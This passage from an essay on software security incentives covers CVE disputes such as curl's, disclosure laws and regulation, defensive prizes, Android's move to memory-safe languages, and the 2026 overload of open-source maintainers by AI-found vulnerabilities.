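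A few papers were much worse than average. One claimed 61 CVEs in internet-connected devices, none of them known to have been fixed. The makers disputed five, confirmed 15 but said they would not release updates, and gave no answer on 32 others, which were in products they had already abandoned. Schloegel and colleagues could find nothing about the remaining nine. In another case, a maintainer fixed a flaw, thanked the finders and said it would not get a CVE, but it got one anyway and a paper claimed it.

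Some CVE entries describe software doing what its developers intended. CVE-2020-28435, for example, lists as a vulnerability the fact that a function for running commands runs the commands it receives. Other finders obtained several CVE numbers for what was essentially one bug. Nearly all the disputed entries came from papers about bug-finding tools, where a long list of CVEs is a convenient way to show that the tool works.

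Several respondents to the survey said that software companies avoid issuing CVEs because CVEs make them look bad in public, and one described a company that refused to issue one for a bug it didn't want to fix. A company's CVE total can therefore depend as much on its honesty as on the quality of its code.

The best-documented dispute concerns curl. On 25 August 2023, someone alerted the project's mailing list to a new entry, CVE-2020-19909, that the maintainers knew nothing about. Stenberg (2023) reports in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* that he could not find out who had filed it. The entry described an ordinary bug that the project had fixed in 2019. If a user asked curl to wait an absurdly long time before retrying a download, curl might retry too soon. NVD had given the bug a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

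Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the entry, and MITRE refused. NVD would not remove it either, since it shows whatever MITRE considers genuine, but it was willing to reconsider the score. Stenberg (2023) writes in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* that NVD staff supported their reassessment with links to Reddit discussions. They eventually lowered the score to 3.3 and linked to Stenberg's complaint from the entry. The false alarm stayed in the database, though, and the maintainers had spent unpaid time disputing it.

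Several people told Stenberg (2023) that the only effective defence was to become a numbering authority. Curl became one, as have Linux and Python. But Stenberg reports that when curl asked MITRE to reject another entry, requested before curl became an authority, MITRE replied that the flaw did "deserve a CVE ID" and that the reporter would probably contest a rejection.

Maintainers understand their project's code, so giving them control over its CVE entries should prevent many bad ones. It also lets them judge their own mistakes. A finder can still appeal to MITRE. The reporter of curl's website-identity bug did, and MITRE sided with the maintainers.

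### One list, one main funder

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA, which pays for the programme, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Some board members announced a CVE Foundation to end the list's dependence on a single government. CIRCL started an alternative scheme in which organisations can issue identifiers without a central authority, and in May the European Union opened a vulnerability database it had already been planning.

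If the CVE programme had shut down, old records would have survived because many organisations keep copies, but new finders would have had no common place to register their work. Alternative lists reduce that risk. If they stop sharing identifiers, though, one flaw could again have three names, and the number of flaws credited to a finder would depend on which list an employer checked.

The programme survived, and the number of entries has since grown sharply. It published more than 250,000 records between 1999 and 2024. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 48,150 for 2025. Two counts for 2026 had reached 100,222 and 97,664 by mid-November. The incident-response association FIRST had forecast 66,000 for all of 2026, but the list passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. Josh Bressers of the security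 company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%.

NVD fully analysed only 28% of the CVEs published in 2025, according to AppSec Santa's *software vulnerability statistics*, a secondary source. With twice as many entries arriving in 2026, the backlog has probably grown unless NVD greatly increased its output. In September CISA proposed a framework for better records (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

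The flood also makes each CVE weaker evidence of its finder's skill. In the earlier example, a single exploit raised the probability that a researcher was skilled to 95%, because unskilled researchers hardly ever produced one. Suppose that AI tools now let 60% of skilled researchers and 30% of unskilled ones earn a CVE in a year. One CVE then raises that probability from 50% to only 67%. An employer who wants to know more has to read the vulnerability report itself.

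## What did laws and regulators change?

CVE credit and bug bounties are largely voluntary for companies. Governments have gone further by removing some of the legal threats against researchers, requiring companies to disclose security failures, and ordering organisations to accept vulnerability reports and fix flaws.

### Permission to look

Two American laws long made it risky to look for vulnerabilities. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so the ban can cover the locks on the software in a car or an insulin pump that its owner wants to test. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes unauthorised access to a computer, which can include a researcher testing a website uninvited.

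The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. In October 2015 the Librarian granted one for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, but delayed most of it for a year. The 2018 version dropped the list of permitted devices. The 2021 version dropped the condition that researchers break no other law, and the Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024. It covers bypassing a lock but not supplying tools for others to use, so a researcher who shares a working exploit may still be at risk.

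In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith research. Under its definition, which it borrowed from the copyright exemption, the researcher has to be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and mainly for the benefit of the people who use the product. Someone who looks for a flaw to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* calls the policy a hard-won victory after years of advocacy. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had made researchers comfortable enough to test, although it doesn't clearly cover all research on AI.

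The policy is weaker than a change in the law because the department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The evidence that it brought more people into the field is mostly testimony like Cohen's. Still, many bounty hunters told Akgul and colleagues that they considered the work risky without such promises, so removing a threat of prison probably mattered to some of them. The benefit went almost entirely to finders, since programmers repairing their employer's own code had never needed permission.

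### Making companies confess

California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A company or state agency that loses control of Californians' personal data has to tell them. Joe Simitian, a legislator who helped introduce the bill, later attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought" and several other accidents. The law was meant to help people protect themselves after a breach, for example by freezing their credit, and to make companies invest in security to avoid having to send the letters. Schneier argues in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that such laws encourage this investment by forcing companies to face the true cost of a breach, much of which otherwise falls on other people.

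Other states followed from 2005, and 45 had such laws by the end of 2009. The staggered dates allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, to compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. They could not simply count breaches, because a law that makes companies report breaches will make breaches appear to increase. They counted identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was:

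thefts = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect

"Law" is 1 if the state has a breach law in that half-year and 0 if it doesn't. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. β is the remaining change associated with having a law. It could be misleading if states passed laws because identity theft was rising, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more theft acted sooner or faster.

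Romanosky and colleagues concluded that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier version of their study, which used data up to 2007, they had estimated a reduction of about 2%, which they could not distinguish from chance.

The 6.1% fall is hard to interpret because the FTC's figures include identity thefts that breaches didn't cause, such as those from stolen wallets. Romanosky and colleagues argue that the laws can affect only thefts caused by breaches, so any fall in the total must come from those. This holds for the number of thefts prevented, but that number is a larger percentage of breach-caused thefts than of all thefts. If the 6.1% is a share of all reported thefts, and breaches caused 35% of them, then breach-caused theft fell by about 17%.

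Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, had two decades of data and asked which parts of the laws made a difference. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari's method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose theft rates had previously moved in the same way. The results differ a good deal by provision:

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
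|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right for them to sue | about 3–5% fewer |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | about 10% fewer |
| Duty to notify even if the data were encrypted | about 10% fewer |
| Duty to notify even if the company sees little risk of harm | about 5% more |

Kesari takes the last row as a sign that shaming companies can backfire. Another possible explanation is that breach letters prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed. All these figures come from victims' reports, so a law that makes people more watchful can raise them even if it doesn't cause more theft.

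Researchers disagree about whether the laws reduced the breaches themselves. Vaaler (2023), *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, gives reasons to expect little effect: companies have weak incentives to invest in security, can't easily tell which business partners protect data well, and can insure themselves against the consequences. Research by Vaaler and a colleague found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed laws. Other researchers, who also made use of states passing their laws at different times, have found a significant fall.

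Companies suffer little when they have to disclose a breach. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) cites a review which found that shareholders of public companies typically lost 0.3%, and only for a short time. It also cites a survey in which just 11% of customers stopped dealing with a company after a breach. Some companies also seem to time their announcements for busy news days.

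In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, tried to make investors pay more attention to security. From 18 December that year, large public companies had to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it was material (important to investors). Estrada (2023), in *CFOs are under the gun as the SEC’s new 4-day data breach*, reported the change as a burden on finance chiefs, whereas breaches had usually been the security department's problem. The rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks and who is responsible.

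The four days start only when the company decides that a breach is material, so executives have some control over the timing. In *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, a dissertation on large American companies, Gao (2023) found that breached companies notified the SEC sooner when they paid their technology and security executives more, and later when they paid their other executives more. In Gao's data, directors with cybersecurity experience slowed notification by weakening the first effect and strengthening the second.

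### Duties to listen and repair

Under a disclosure law, a company can remain insecure as long as it reports the resulting breaches. More recently, governments have begun to require the defensive work itself.

In September 2020 CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies within about six months. Each policy had to explain how outsiders could report a flaw and promise not to pursue legal action against people who followed it in good faith. Within two years it had to cover every system the agency exposed to the internet. Agencies also had to set target times for acknowledging and resolving reports, but they didn't have to pay for reports.

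Two international standards describe how an organisation should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving them and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the less visible work of investigating and repairing the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who made the case for Microsoft's bounty, co-edited both. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, says laws around the world now incorporate both standards. Standards are only advice until a law or contract refers to them, but 30111 at least treats repair as a process that needs staff and procedures.

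The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, from baby monitors to phone apps. Its reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the manufacturer has a month to send the final report.

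Companies report actively exploited vulnerabilities through a single website built by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was running by 14 September. The lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) write in *Get Ready* that companies' disclosure had until then depended mainly on voluntary sharing.

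The reporting duty applies only to vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and most are never exploited. For example, the serious curl flaw that Luna Tong reported in September would have triggered the duty only if somebody had exploited it before the patch came out.

More than fifty security specialists also warned in a 2023 open letter that the duty would lead governments to accumulate details of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could exploit or thieves could steal. The concern about intelligence agencies reflects a problem Ross Anderson described, in which an agency earns more credit for attacking than for protecting. The final law lets the national response team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases, and the European Commission set out the conditions in December 2025. A delay means fewer governments know about the flaw, but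 the government whose team received the report still does.

The larger change comes in December 2027, when the rules for products themselves take effect. They are the only measure so far aimed directly at building secure products and fixing vulnerabilities. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, fix any found later without delay, and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) stresses that manufacturers remain responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's working life.

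The Act is more lenient toward open-source software. It doesn't apply to volunteers who don't sell their work. "Stewards", such as foundations that support software used in commercial products, have lighter duties and face no fines. They must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they help develop the product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

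A company that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. This could bring projects like curl more patches. But nothing obliges the company to pay the people who review them, and reporting a flaw without a fix adds to the workload that overwhelmed curl's maintainers.

### Who got hired, and who got promoted

Breach laws created a public record of which companies had been breached and when, and economists have used it to study hiring. Bana and colleagues matched it with nearly all American online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. They compared advertisements before and after a breach at 1,435 organisations, using 87,628 organisations without a breach as a comparison group. A breach raised the chance that an organisation advertised a cybersecurity job in a given month by about two percentage points. Breaches of paper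 records had no such effect, which suggests that the companies were responding to a failure of computer security and weren't just growing.

Breached companies also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. Bana and colleagues call this hiring symbolic because it addresses the embarrassment but not the cause of the breach. They compare it to putting up an alarm company's sticker without installing the alarm. Companies whose breaches attracted a surge of news coverage and internet searches shifted their hiring towards security staff. Publicity therefore seems to affect what companies do as well as how they look, but most breaches attract little of it. The security jobs mainly involved detecting and analysing threats, not preventing them.

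These results concern breaches, and involve the laws only because they make breaches public. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) studied legal changes directly. In 2015 the British data protection regulator no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines. In 2018 the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

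Koutroumpis and colleagues used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries it watched most closely, then compared them with other industries in the same local job markets. In the closely watched industries, the share of job advertisements that listed security skills rose by 26% after the first change and by up to 52% after the second. The increase came from companies that depended heavily on data, and was larger in those with plenty of cash.

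The 2018 result is more convincing. The 2015 reform amended rules on electronic communications and was aimed largely at nuisance calls and texts, so it is an unlikely reason to hire security staff. Something else, such as preparation for the 2018 law, may already have been increasing demand in those industries, and may explain part of the later increase too. Job advertisements also don't always lead to hires. Even so, the threat of a large fine seems to get a stronger response than the threat of mild embarrassment. It also lowered the rate at which new firms entered the closely watched industries by up to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of about 12%, and raised the rate at which firms closed by up to 0.9 points, from about 7%.

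Security chiefs have also risen in rank, at least according to company filings. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, reviewed the filings of America's hundred largest companies and found that 70% said their chief information security officer briefed the board, up from 9% in 2018. Part of this increase must reflect new disclosure rules, because the SEC now requires companies to describe arrangements they could previously leave out. A better sign is that the share mentioning cybersecurity in at least one director's biography rose from 34% to 71%, even though the SEC rule doesn't ask about directors' expertise.

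But among large companies more broadly, about 40% of filings mentioned no security chief, according to MSSP Alert's *CSO CISOs no mention in 40 of large companies SEC cybersecurity filings*. When the rule took effect, a SecurityWeek contributor had predicted that it would finally force companies to consider giving security leaders a say in top-level decisions, but many evidently decided they could comply without doing so.

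Some companies promote security chiefs for other reasons. Gao found that a company was more likely to have one in top management if its competitors had done the same or had suffered breaches. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* found fewer breaches from 2003 to 2008 at companies that included a technology executive in top management, and at those that paid the executive a higher salary. Such promotions may help prevent breaches, but well-run companies may also be more likely to promote these executives, pay them well and avoid breaches. None of this work shows that a law raised defenders' pay.

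### Blame without power

As security chiefs gained rank, they also became easier to blame. Two American cases frightened many of them, though the cases are quite different.

In 2016 two hackers copied data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had recently testified to it. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty and had them sign nondisclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. A judge sentenced him in May 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

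Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's security. Its evidence included internal presentations in which Brown had warned colleagues about weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

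Sullivan was convicted of hiding a breach, so honest security chiefs have little to fear from his case. Brown's case is more troubling, even though it failed. A security chief can usually recommend spending but not order it, so their main protection is a written record of their warnings. The SEC used Brown's written warnings against him. Other security chiefs will have noticed that he spent two years as a defendant even though no court found against him.

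Security Boulevard's *SEC rule poses new challenges for CISOs* (2023) called the disclosure rule a "make-or-break moment" for the job, and HackerOne's *What Do New Cybersecurity Rules Mean For CISOs?* said many security chiefs were anxious about it. Personal legal risk may give them bargaining power, since someone who could end up in court has a good reason to demand a budget, or to resign publicly if refused. It could also discourage able people from taking the job. Anecdotes support both possibilities, and settling the question would require data on who turns such jobs down.

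A more basic criticism is that regulation creates jobs nobody admires. The studies of hiring and rank don't refute this because they don't measure admiration, and much of the new work does consist of filing notifications and documenting procedures. The law has probably done more for the reputation of finders, whose work the Justice Department now officially describes as good-faith research, than for that of anyone who writes patches. But it does give fixers and builders a stronger position inside their own companies. From December 2027, for example, a programmer in Europe who wants to delay a release because of a known flaw will be able to argue that releasing it could lead to a fine.

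## Who is rewarded for fixing flaws and building defences?

People who fix flaws and build defences have been rewarded most at large companies, which own their code and can pay people to improve it. Rewards have been smallest in open-source projects, where AI systems now find real flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. Since 2011, several organisations have offered prize money for defensive work, with mixed results.

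### Prizes for defence

Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize at Black Hat in August 2011, asking for inventions that would block whole classes of attack. Adobe's security director, Brad Arkin, said in Microsoft's announcement of the finalists that the industry had historically rewarded researchers for reporting individual vulnerabilities. The contest drew 20 entries in eight months. Microsoft (2012) gave 40% of the marks for impact, 30% for practicality and 30% for how hard the defence would be to bypass.

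All three finalists defended against return-oriented programming. Windows could already refuse to run code that an attacker had smuggled into memory as data, so attackers strung together short pieces of the program's own code, each ending in a "return" instruction that jumped to the next. Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student, won the top prize of $200,000 for kBouncer. Intel processors keep a record of their latest jumps, and kBouncer searched it for returns that no normal program would make. Ivan Fratric won $50,000 for ROPGuard, which made related checks without the processor's record, and Jared DeMott won $10,000. *Microsoft pays big to strengthen software defense* (2012) describes the ceremony as a packed club party with dancers and confetti.

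eWeek reported that Microsoft had put ROPGuard into EMET, a free tool that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit, before it announced the winner. Within weeks a researcher published a way around ROPGuard, and in 2014 academics showed how to defeat kBouncer too. Microsoft retired EMET in 2018 but moved several of ROPGuard's checks into Windows, so the runner-up's idea lasted longer in Microsoft's products than that of the winner, kBouncer.

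Microsoft didn't hold a second contest. In Luta Security's account, Katie Moussouris, who created the prize, describes it as a step towards getting Microsoft and other big vendors to pay hackers for their help. The bounties that followed in 2013 offered up to $50,000 for a defensive idea, but only if it was submitted with a new attack. The first $100,000 payment went to James Forshaw for a new exploitation technique. Forshaw and Fratric later took jobs at Google looking for vulnerabilities.

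Facebook and USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, started the Internet Defense Prize in 2014 with $50,000 and doubled the sum a year later. The first winners, Johannes Dahse and Thorsten Holz, wrote a tool that finds a subtle kind of flaw in websites. The 2015 winners, from Georgia Tech, built a detector for a common programming error and found eleven previously unknown flaws with it in Firefox and a widely used programming library. Both projects helped defenders, but their most visible results were the flaws they found.

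The 2016 prize went to New Hope, which was more clearly built for protection. It was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to work out. Google was already trying it in a test version of Chrome, and ended the trial within months. New Hope never became a standard, but Kyber, a related design by some of the same people, became a US standard in 2024. A prize committee that checks only whether the winning product survived would miss this kind of success.

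Google's Patch Rewards program, which began in October 2013, pays for improvements to open-source software. Rewards first ranged from $500 to $3,133.70, and Google soon raised the maximum to $10,000. A patch had to do more than repair a known bug, which excluded most ordinary fixing. The project's maintainers also had to accept the patch before Google would pay, which protected Google from paying for useless code but relied on maintainers to review it. In 2020 Google began offering some projects $5,000 or $30,000 in advance, which is more useful to a maintainer who needs money to make time for the work.

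Google kept its Patch Rewards scheme open when it paused part of its open-source bug bounty in October 2026. It suggested the scheme to researchers as an alternative (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). This shifts some of the incentive from reporting flaws to fixing them, although maintainers still have to read the patches.

### Scoring the patch

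The most generous of these efforts was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's DARPA. Teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. DARPA (2025) gave patching a flaw three times the weight of finding one, required the patched software to keep working, and reduced some scores as time passed. Prizes totalled more than $29 million. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven semifinal winners, and the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

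The organisers planted flaws in copies of real software, so they knew how many there were to find:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patches as a share of finds | 68% | 80% |

The last row is the most relevant to fixing, and it improved less than the others. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives averages of about $152 per task and 45 minutes to submit a patch. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. Curl and much of the internet's older software are written in C, so the systems failed where repairs are badly needed.

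All seven teams agreed to release their systems as free software. DARPA and its partners added $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record. That is about a twentieth of the competition's prize money. The addition was sensible because a contest can judge a patch by running tests, but a maintainer must also decide whether the patch will break something for users and whether anyone will understand it in five years.

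AI systems have improved a good deal since then, but their patches still need checking. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study of AI-written repairs, and the episode's title states the study's main result. Anthropic's OSS Scanner often included a suggested patch with its findings on curl in November. Stenberg writes that a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

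### Prevention as a job

After Bill Gates's 2002 memo, Microsoft made prevention part of ordinary engineering, in an overhaul it called Trustworthy Computing. About 8,500 people who worked on Windows stopped adding features for roughly two months to look for security problems, which cost around $100 million. In 2004 Microsoft made security steps compulsory for most of its products. Teams had to work out in advance how someone might attack a design, avoid functions known to be dangerous, run automated checks, and pass a final security review before release. Specialists in each of these steps now had a career, and the review gave them some power over the release date, which programmers in the 1990s had lacked.

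The change was less permanent than it looked. In 2014 Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff to other divisions. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems, and the next year a government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. The breach came nine years after the reorganisation, which may not have caused it. Microsoft then went back to rewarding prevention directly, tying part of its top executives' pay to security goals and adding security to every employee's performance review.

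Google's Project Zero, founded in 2014, employs researchers to look for flaws in any company's widely used products. Finding flaws for the team is one of the most admired jobs in the field. The team puts pressure on fixers through its deadline, normally publishing a flaw after 90 days whether or not the vendor has repaired it. It has also published figures on how long vendors take. Of the 376 flaws it reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021, vendors had fixed 351, or 93%, by early 2022. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though they may have become faster for other reasons too. Still, the figures give engineering managers a reason to assign staff to repairs, because they can compare their company's speed with a competitor's.

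The best-measured case of prevention is Android, Google's operating system for phones. Many of the worst flaws in C and C++ programs come from reading or writing the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, rule out most of these mistakes. From about 2019 Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. Its engineers have published the results:

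| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all its vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | | under 20% |

It may seem odd that this worked without a rewrite. The reason is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and repair those in old code. Google estimated that code five years old has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is steady, the number halves every h years, where

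h = 5 / log₂(3.4) ≈ 2.8 years, or 5 / log₂(7.4) ≈ 1.7 years.

A team that stops adding memory flaws can therefore expect the remaining ones to dwindle through ordinary maintenance.

The share in the last column exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because other kinds of vulnerability increased. The figures imply about 293 vulnerabilities in 2019, of which 70 were unrelated to memory, and about 243 in 2022, of which 158 were. If the number unrelated to memory had stayed at 70, the memory share in 2022 would have been 55% instead of 35%. The number of memory vulnerabilities is a better measure, and it fell 62% in three years. But memory flaws made up 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities in 2022, so removing them improved security more than a count of them shows.

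Android's builders thus have a falling number that outsiders can see, which most people who prevent harm lack. But the same measure would show much less improvement for some projects. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, Stenberg attributes 14, or 17%, to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, so a version in Rust would still have had the other 67.

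Two such versions of curl appeared in the autumn of 2026. The makers of one say AI agents produced it in a few weeks for $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In the same weeks, curl's developers made a little over 200 bug fixes that neither copy had. A hobbyist can now afford to build safer software, but someone then has to maintain it for years.

### More real flaws than people to fix them

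In 2026 curl's problem changed from false reports to true ones. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, from May, that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another of his posts, 15 to 16% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, at least three times the share in 2025. Reports had also doubled in a year, so curl had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to repair.

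Stenberg was working through the reports almost every day, for even longer than his usual 50-hour weeks and late evenings, and his wife had begun to worry. He said the pressure was mainly mental, because the team had no legal obligation to respond. His guide for reporters, on daniel.haxx.se, asks them to send a patch with each finding, even if the patch is imperfect.

Other projects describe the same overload. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70.

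Some finders now do more of the sorting themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. But even careful searches can leave maintainers with a lot to read. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly letter of 12 June that the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

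PHP, a programming language that runs perhaps 70% of websites, shows what can happen when nobody has time for a hard repair. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 PHP's developers patched two critical flaws that AI-assisted researchers had found, and governments and companies around the world took websites offline. The flaws were about a decade old, and an outside audit had already found one of them in 2024.

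Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the PHP Foundation's explanation of the delay in patching. Some fixes would have broken existing programs, some might have let attackers crash servers, and others would have required changes to many add-ons that PHP's developers didn't control. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. The few people who understood that part of the code were busy, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work stopped and restarted for months. The flaws drew serious attention only after the AI companies' review in August 2026, and the patch followed about two months later.

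Someone else finding the flaw in 2024 would have made no difference, because the PHP project already knew about it. But the danger became much harder to dismiss in 2026.

### Who pays for the repairs?

The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Barron told Reuters that the project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of contributors had not doubled (*PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). The foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, *A structural failure*, 2026). Quintin argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026) that companies should contribute staff as well as money.

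Disasters have brought in money before. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks a group of large technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for critical open-source software, which soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects that once "shipped a horrible bug" and then got the staff to prevent the next one, and he sometimes thinks curl would be better off if it had done the same. He is joking, but the complaint is serious, since curl's maintainers have spent decades avoiding the kind of disaster that would have attracted funding.

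Much more money is now on offer, but not all of it is for maintainers. Poireault counts at least five industry coalitions announced between May and July 2026. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, aims to serve Red Hat's business customers, whose packages may be at risk. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to receive vulnerabilities and get them patched at unprecedented speed. Quincy Castro, security chief of Chainguard, which leads another of the coalitions, says banks have approached the company with flaws they found using AI and can't fix.

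These schemes could produce many patches, but whether they relieve maintainers depends on who reviews the patches and keeps them working. A company that repairs its customers' copy of a program protects those customers, but the original still needs the fix, and a maintainer has to review it if the company submits it to the project.

People close to the work aren't confident that the money will reach them. Robin Bender Ginn, who runs the OpenJS Foundation for JavaScript projects, said in November that "we're running on fumes". Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, worried that people would not care enough to act. Both were speaking to Politico, as quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* is more hopeful, arguing that earlier funding had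 PHP ready for October's flaws. Both views can be true, because a small budget may be enough to organise an emergency release but too small to free an expert for months of difficult redesign.

### What the lasting defences had in common

Most of the defences that lasted had an owner who could change the product and pay for the work. Google could decide which languages Android's programmers would use. Microsoft could put ROPGuard into its own tool without waiting for the judges, and later build the useful parts into Windows. Visible measures, such as Android's falling count of memory-safety bugs and Project Zero's repair times, also helped because managers and outsiders could see progress they would otherwise have missed.

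Named prizes seem to matter least. Android's change of programming languages didn't depend on one, and kBouncer, which won the largest individual award of its kind, was broken within two years. Prizes may still draw people into defence, but nobody appears to have followed the entrants' careers closely enough to know, and the best-known entrants went on to find flaws.

PHP in 2024 is a fair test of this explanation. The project had a report from competent auditors, but no one had both the authority to choose among unpleasant fixes and the time to carry one out. More money alone might not have settled the disagreement, so the lack of a clear owner probably mattered as well as the lack of staff. Fear of an attack prompted a fix in 2026 that an owner with a budget could have made two years earlier.

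curl has a clear owner and unusually good public records. Its founder has prestige too, including two Swedish gold medals, though those honour a lifetime of building curl more than the daily work of repairing it. What it lacks is enough money to share that work among more people. When Stenberg described the pressure in May, he asked companies to buy support contracts and predicted that nothing significant would change. The July pause, which sold none, bore him out.

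## What standing do evaluation, red teaming and oversight research have in AI?

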